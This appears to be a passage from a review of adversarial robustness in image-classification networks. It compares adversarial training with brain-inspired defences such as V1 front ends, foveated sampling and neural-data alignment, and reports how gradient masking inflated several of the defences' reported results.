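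The 17 networks also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. Qian and colleagues had found that robust networks were very similar to one another on less unusual pictures, but that similarity apparently does not extend to pictures like these.

All 21 networks were trained against one threat model, ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and the results may differ for other threat models. The researchers used ready-made networks with different training recipes, and only one trained copy of each, so they make no claims about which design is most human-like. The study shows that adversarial training is not enough to give a network human categories. It cannot show whether the training moved these networks closer to people or further away, because the researchers did not test any ordinarily trained networks for comparison.

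People may have similar faults that stay hidden, since nobody can aim such a search at a particular person. The comparison with the 17 untargeted networks avoids this problem, because the search targeted neither those networks nor the participants.

### What the training objective leaves open

Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the training objective, which constrains the network only on photographs and small changes to them. Suppose pictures lie along a line, with all photographs of cats between 0 and 1 and all photographs of dogs between 5 and 6. If an attack can move a picture by at most 0.5, a network is perfectly robust with its boundary anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5. One network might put the boundary at 2 and another at 4, while people put it at 3.

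People and both networks then agree on every photograph and every permitted perturbation of it. The two networks disagree on everything between 2 and 4, so a search for controversial pictures would find examples there. People would agree with one network from 2 to 3 and with the other from 3 to 4. Each network would therefore match people's answers half the time in that range, even though both are perfectly robust.

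In real datasets such as CIFAR-10, the gap that Yang and colleagues measured between classes is much wider than the perturbations allowed in training, and the training objective does not constrain where in the rest of the gap the boundary falls. The objective also does not determine which cars should be harder to recognise than others, provided that the network labels them all correctly, so it gives little reason to expect a higher decision variable correlation.

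However, this explanation does not account for the evidence that robust networks are more human-like. The metamers began as noise and ended far from any photograph, where the training objective does not constrain the network, yet adversarial training still made them easier to recognise. This is probably because a network uses the same features for all images. If training stops it from relying on faint textures in images close to photographs, it will rely on them less in other images too.

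A network with more human-like features may still not categorize images as people do, because it also has to weigh those features against each other. Given a blend of a lion and a race car, two networks and a person might all respond to the mane and the wheels but weigh them differently. The steering experiments and metamers mainly test the features, while controversial stimuli also test the weighting.

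One way to constrain the space between classes is to train a classifier to model what pictures of each class look like, instead of only training it to tell the classes apart. Reznik and colleagues report that in the earlier experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10, these generative classifiers predicted people's answers to controversial images better than purely discriminative ones did. This is still untested for ImageNet classes.

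## Can features copied from the brain replace adversarial training?

Several groups have tried to make networks robust by building in features of the eye or brain instead of training on attacks. This would avoid most of the extra computation and perhaps some of the loss in clean accuracy. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) pointed out that it is unclear whether brains search for their own adversarial examples and learn from them, so they looked for a protection that a brain might plausibly use.

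### Units pushed to their limits

Nayebi and Ganguli started from the explanation that networks fail because many small changes add up. Neurons may be less prone to this. A neuron collects its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, where only tens or hundreds of inputs can add up linearly. Many parts of a dendrite behave more like switches that are far above or below their threshold, so a small change in the input rarely has any effect.

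The researchers did not simulate dendrites. They trained networks with a penalty that pushes units into saturation, the range where a unit's output barely changes with its input. A sigmoid unit, for example, turns its total input z into an output σ(z) between 0 and 1, and the slope of this curve is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and almost zero when z is far from 0 in either direction. For these units, the penalty was

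λ × (sum of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) over all units in all layers)

and the weight λ grew gradually during training.

Nayebi and Ganguli tested a saturated convolutional network on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.25. It classified 98.5% of FGSM examples correctly, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network and 83.8% for one trained on FGSM examples. All three had a clean accuracy of about 99.3%. They also reported that the saturated network strongly resisted multi-step attacks.

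However, flat slopes can also cause gradient masking. At z = 20, a sigmoid's output is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, making the computed slope exactly zero. If an attacker halves z while computing slopes, the output is still 0.99995, but the slope is about 0.00005, small but usable.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, applied this kind of correction to saturated networks they had trained themselves. With ordinary FGSM, the computed gradient was zero at every pixel for 97.9% of the images, so the attack left those images unchanged and the sigmoid network scored 96.6%. With the corrected slopes, its accuracy fell to 1.7%. The accuracy of a saturated ReLU network fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

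They did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the 2017 networks would fail in the same way. But the corrected attack broke their copies even though it was still a one-step attack, the weakest kind in common use.

### Uneven sampling and several fixations

The light-sensitive cones in a primate's retina are packed tightly at the centre of gaze and thin out towards the edges, whereas a standard network gets equally spaced pixels. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) resampled each picture in a similar way to the retina, with many samples near a fixation point and few far from it. They chose the fixation point at random during training. At test time, they averaged the network's label scores over five fixation points, one in the middle and four towards the corners.

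The second feature they tried imitates the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, where neurons respond to patches of the scene of different sizes. The program cut four squares around each fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resized them all to 40 pixels wide and gave each to a separate branch of the network.

Uneven sampling did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 62.9% on ImageNet, compared with 59.5% for a standard network and 61.3% for one that averaged its answers over ordinary crops. The version with four sizes scored 56.3%. Both features raised accuracy under attack by up to 30 points at budgets up to 0.02 (about 5/255), though in some tests they made no difference. They hardly helped at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, both did worse than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

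These gains are more credible than those from saturation. Vuyyuru and colleagues let the gradient pass through the sampling step, found that PGD did at least as much damage as FGSM, and ran some attacks for up to 1,000 steps with little further loss of accuracy. Resampling the picture evenly did not improve robustness, so the uneven spacing must matter. They suspect it leads the network to learn larger shapes. However, most of their attacks had only 5 or 20 steps, and nobody outside the team designed an attack for these tests.

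### A model of primary visual cortex, with noise

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first measured how well 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, and how accurate each network was under very small attacks. The two measures correlated at 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. This suggested that a network with a more realistic V1 might be more robust.

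Their design, VOneNet, replaces the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of V1. The model has three stages:

1. A set of 512 filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and angle in one part of the picture. The researchers drew the widths, angles and sizes from measurements of real neurons.
2. Two types of unit. Half imitate "simple" cells, which respond only if the bright and dark stripes are in the right places. The other half imitate "complex" cells, which respond wherever the stripes fall within their patch.
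3. Random noise. A real neuron fires a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture, and the variance of this number is about equal to its average. The model adds noise with the same property, in training and in use.

The researchers scaled the units to match V1 neurons over 25 milliseconds, during which the average response to a picture is 0.324 spikes. The noise has a variance of 0.324, so its standard deviation is 0.57, which is larger than the average response.

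Random noise can mislead an attacker, so Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs at every PGD step and let it pass through the whole front end. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with the V1 front end was still about 30% accurate, while an ordinary ResNet-50 was less than 1% accurate. A more thorough search for adversarial images lowered the first model's accuracy only to about 26%. Much of the benefit remained when they switched the noise off during the attack, so training with noise seems to have changed what the later layers learned.

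However, the attack budgets were tiny. The smaller of the two ℓ∞ budgets was 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNet beat the best rival defence by about three points on a score that averaged attacks with common image damage such as blur and noise, but adversarial training did better on the attacks alone. The V1 front end also reduced accuracy in fog, though by less than adversarial training did. Accuracy was 43.6% for the ordinary network, 30.1% for VOneNet and 8.4% for the adversarially trained network.

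When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted the paper, its summary of the reviews noted some concerns about how the researchers had assessed robustness. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, later tested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. They put different front ends on the same small network and compared them with adversarial training:

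| Front end or training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model with neural noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelets with weak noise | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets with stronger noise | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% |

The first and last rows are a fair comparison because their clean accuracy is almost the same. Under PGD, adversarial training kept more than three times as many images correct as the V1 network, whose 9.5% accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes. Under AutoAttack, the V1 network scored 27.6% and adversarial training 26.2%. But PGD had already brought the V1 network's accuracy much lower, so AutoAttack must have worked poorly against the noise.

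The wavelets in the table are fixed mathematical filters, with no settings taken from monkeys. They still did much better than the V1 model once Su and Kempe added random noise of equal size everywhere. Like V1, wavelets respond to stripes of different widths and angles, so the general idea of V1 may be useful even if the detailed measurements are not. Neither front end worked without noise, and stronger noise greatly reduced clean accuracy.

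Su and Kempe's network had only three layers, and their pictures were far smaller than those the V1 model was designed for. A larger network on ImageNet might do better against changes of the standard size. Their experiment still shows that VOneNet's success against tiny changes does not predict its performance against standard ones. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, a 2024 survey, describes a later version that combines several V1 models, each suited to a particular kind of attack or image damage.

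### Training on recordings from brains

Another approach leaves the network's design alone and trains it to respond to pictures as a brain does. The training program minimises

classification loss + λ × alignment loss

where the alignment loss measures the mismatch between the network's responses and recorded neural responses to the same pictures. Nobody needs the recordings once training is over. The finished network can have an ordinary design with no added noise, which removes two common causes of gradient masking.

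The first studies used data from V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* describes two of them, one in which mouse recordings made a network more robust and another in which macaque recordings improved accuracy on damaged images. But the recordings may not have supplied much information. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reports that researchers got comparable gains when they replaced V1 data with random noise that had similar statistics. The extra loss term may therefore work mainly by reducing overfitting.

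In 2022, Dapello and colleagues trained late layers of a network to match recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). Jain and colleagues report that the network then matched IT better, even for macaques and pictures left out of training. It also became more robust to attacks and behaved more like people. The improvement on new macaques is good evidence that the network learned something general about IT, but it does not show how the method compares with adversarial training at a budget of 4/255 or 8/255.

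Jain and colleagues aligned a small network with V1, V4 and IT simultaneously. They tested it on 19 kinds of image corruption but not on adversarial attacks. The best of three alignment losses improved accuracy on four kinds of corruption, and the worst on none. Randomising the recordings made no difference with one of the losses, so the earlier doubt about V1 data also applies to some of these results.

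Recordings from people have passed a stricter test. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, used brain scans of people looking at photographs to guide networks, one for each of seven areas along the ventral stream, the pathway that recognises objects. Guidance from later areas made networks more robust than guidance from V1. Neither random signals nor real scans paired with the wrong pictures gave the same benefit, so the match between picture and response mattered.

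Shao and colleagues then asked whether guidance works by changing which spatial frequencies a network uses. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255 and measured how much of the perturbation fell in each frequency band, since an attack concentrates on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. The more robust networks relied more on coarse patterns and on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles across the picture, which earlier work had found critical for human recognition. The correlation between reliance on the middle band and the gain in robustness was 0.98.

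A correlation that high makes the middle band look like the cause. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained new networks on sets of pictures in which 30% or 50% had only one band intact. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, and the researchers randomly shifted the waves in all the other bands, which destroys the shapes in those bands without changing the bands' strength.

The new networks came to rely on the chosen band, but relying on the middle band made them less robust, especially when the researchers treated more pictures. Relying on coarse patterns made networks slightly more robust, but they gained less robustness than the guided networks despite shifting much further towards coarse patterns. Encouraging both bands also left networks less robust than ordinary training did. The change in frequencies is therefore probably a side effect of guidance, not the main reason it works.

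Shao and colleagues suspect the real cause is how the brain arranges categories relative to one another, but this experiment did not test that. They summarised robustness as the area under a curve of accuracy against budget. A network can increase this area by doing better at a budget of 1/255 while still failing almost completely at 4/255, so a larger area does not by itself show that guidance can replace adversarial training.

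### A retina that smooths the picture

In the retina, neighbouring light-sensitive cells share electric current through channels called gap junctions, which smooths out noise. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of these cells, one per pixel. The current into cell i from a neighbour j is

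current = g × (Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

where V is a cell's voltage and g is how easily current flows. A cell brighter than its neighbours therefore loses some of the difference to them. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds per picture, and the peak voltages form a new picture for an ordinary network to classify.

Yue and colleagues tested this filter on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures. When they also trained on pictures with random black and white dots, a ResNet-50 behind the filter scored 75.71% under FGSM and 83.09% under PGD. PGD should be the stronger attack, so a higher score under PGD is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. A second network also scored higher under PGD, while a third scored about 69% to 70% under both attacks.

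The attack budgets cannot explain this reversal, because PGD's was 0.03 and FGSM's only 0.015. But PGD may not have used its full budget, which could account for part of the reversal. It took 30 steps of 0.0012, and if nine of them moved a pixel in the opposite direction to the other 21, that pixel would end up only 0.0144 from its starting value. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 0.015.

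The main problem is that Yue and colleagues made the altered pictures using the network alone and only afterwards passed them through the filter, so the tests were not white-box attacks on the whole system. PGD fits its perturbation more closely to the unfiltered network than FGSM does, so the filter may remove more of its effect. This does not always happen, because PGD did more damage than FGSM when training did not include the dots (47.5% against 56.9%).

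Yue and colleagues ran the missing test themselves. They rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network so that gradients could pass through it, and both attacks then succeeded. The perturbations looked like those for an unprotected network. They concluded that the filter probably masks the gradient. Their comparison with adversarial training, in which the filter had done better, was therefore unequal, because the adversarially trained network had no filter for the attack to ignore.

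They suggest that masking may still protect real eyes, because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. But an attacker with a good model of the retina would not need such signals and could compute the slopes on a computer, as Yue and colleagues did with their own filter.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Human eyes make tiny movements even when a person stares at one spot, so the brain gets many slightly different views of the same thing. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) imitated this in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They gave a network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with small random shifts and noise. They also took predictions from several of the network's layers, because an attack on the final answer often leaves the earlier layers' predictions intact. A voting rule then combined the predictions so that no single layer dominated.

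The results seemed remarkable. Without adversarial training, the network reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was higher than any on the leaderboard. Attacks on the network also produced recognisable features of the target class, as they do with adversarially trained networks.

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-tested the defence later that year in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* and found that the randomness and the voting rule both masked the gradient. Standard adaptive attacks cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. A network can therefore have gradients that look meaningful to people without being robust.

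In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) similarly combined predictions from the middle layers of a ResNet with nature-inspired noise during training. Jabary found the design promising but could not get robustness free of tradeoffs without adversarial training.

### Comparing and combining the two

Comparing the V1 model with the leading network on RobustBench would be unfair, because that network is far larger and was trained on many more pictures. On Su and Kempe's small network, adversarial training beat the V1 model by 22 points under PGD and the best wavelet version by about 7. Adversarial training also had better clean accuracy, by 12 points over the wavelets. There is a better case for keeping the uneven sampling of Vuyyuru and colleagues, because it barely reduces clean accuracy, but its benefit fades at the point where the standard perturbation budgets become difficult.

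A brain-inspired feature could still help when added to adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that light adversarial training raised their scores to about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. Those figures are poor evidence that the combination works, because they come from the same test that had greatly overestimated the defence on its own. A proper test, which none of the experiments described here ran, would train the same network adversarially with and without the feature, then attack both versions with full knowledge of it.

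Adding a V1 front end may bring only a modest gain. In the 2020 comparison, adversarially trained networks already predicted V1 responses better than any of the others, and the V1 model fell in the middle of their range. Adversarial training may thus produce much of what the front end would add. The front end's noise would also increase the computation needed for training. With ten attack steps, an update takes about 23 forward passes, but averaging the gradient over ten noisy runs at every attack step would raise this to about 203.

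Guidance from brain recordings would be easier to combine with adversarial training, because it adds a term to the loss and leaves the attack unchanged. It also addresses how a network should respond to pictures far from any permitted perturbation, which the min-max objective does not cover. However, the recordings are scarce. Jain and colleagues had IT responses to 3,200 pictures, while the strongest robust networks needed many millions of training pictures.
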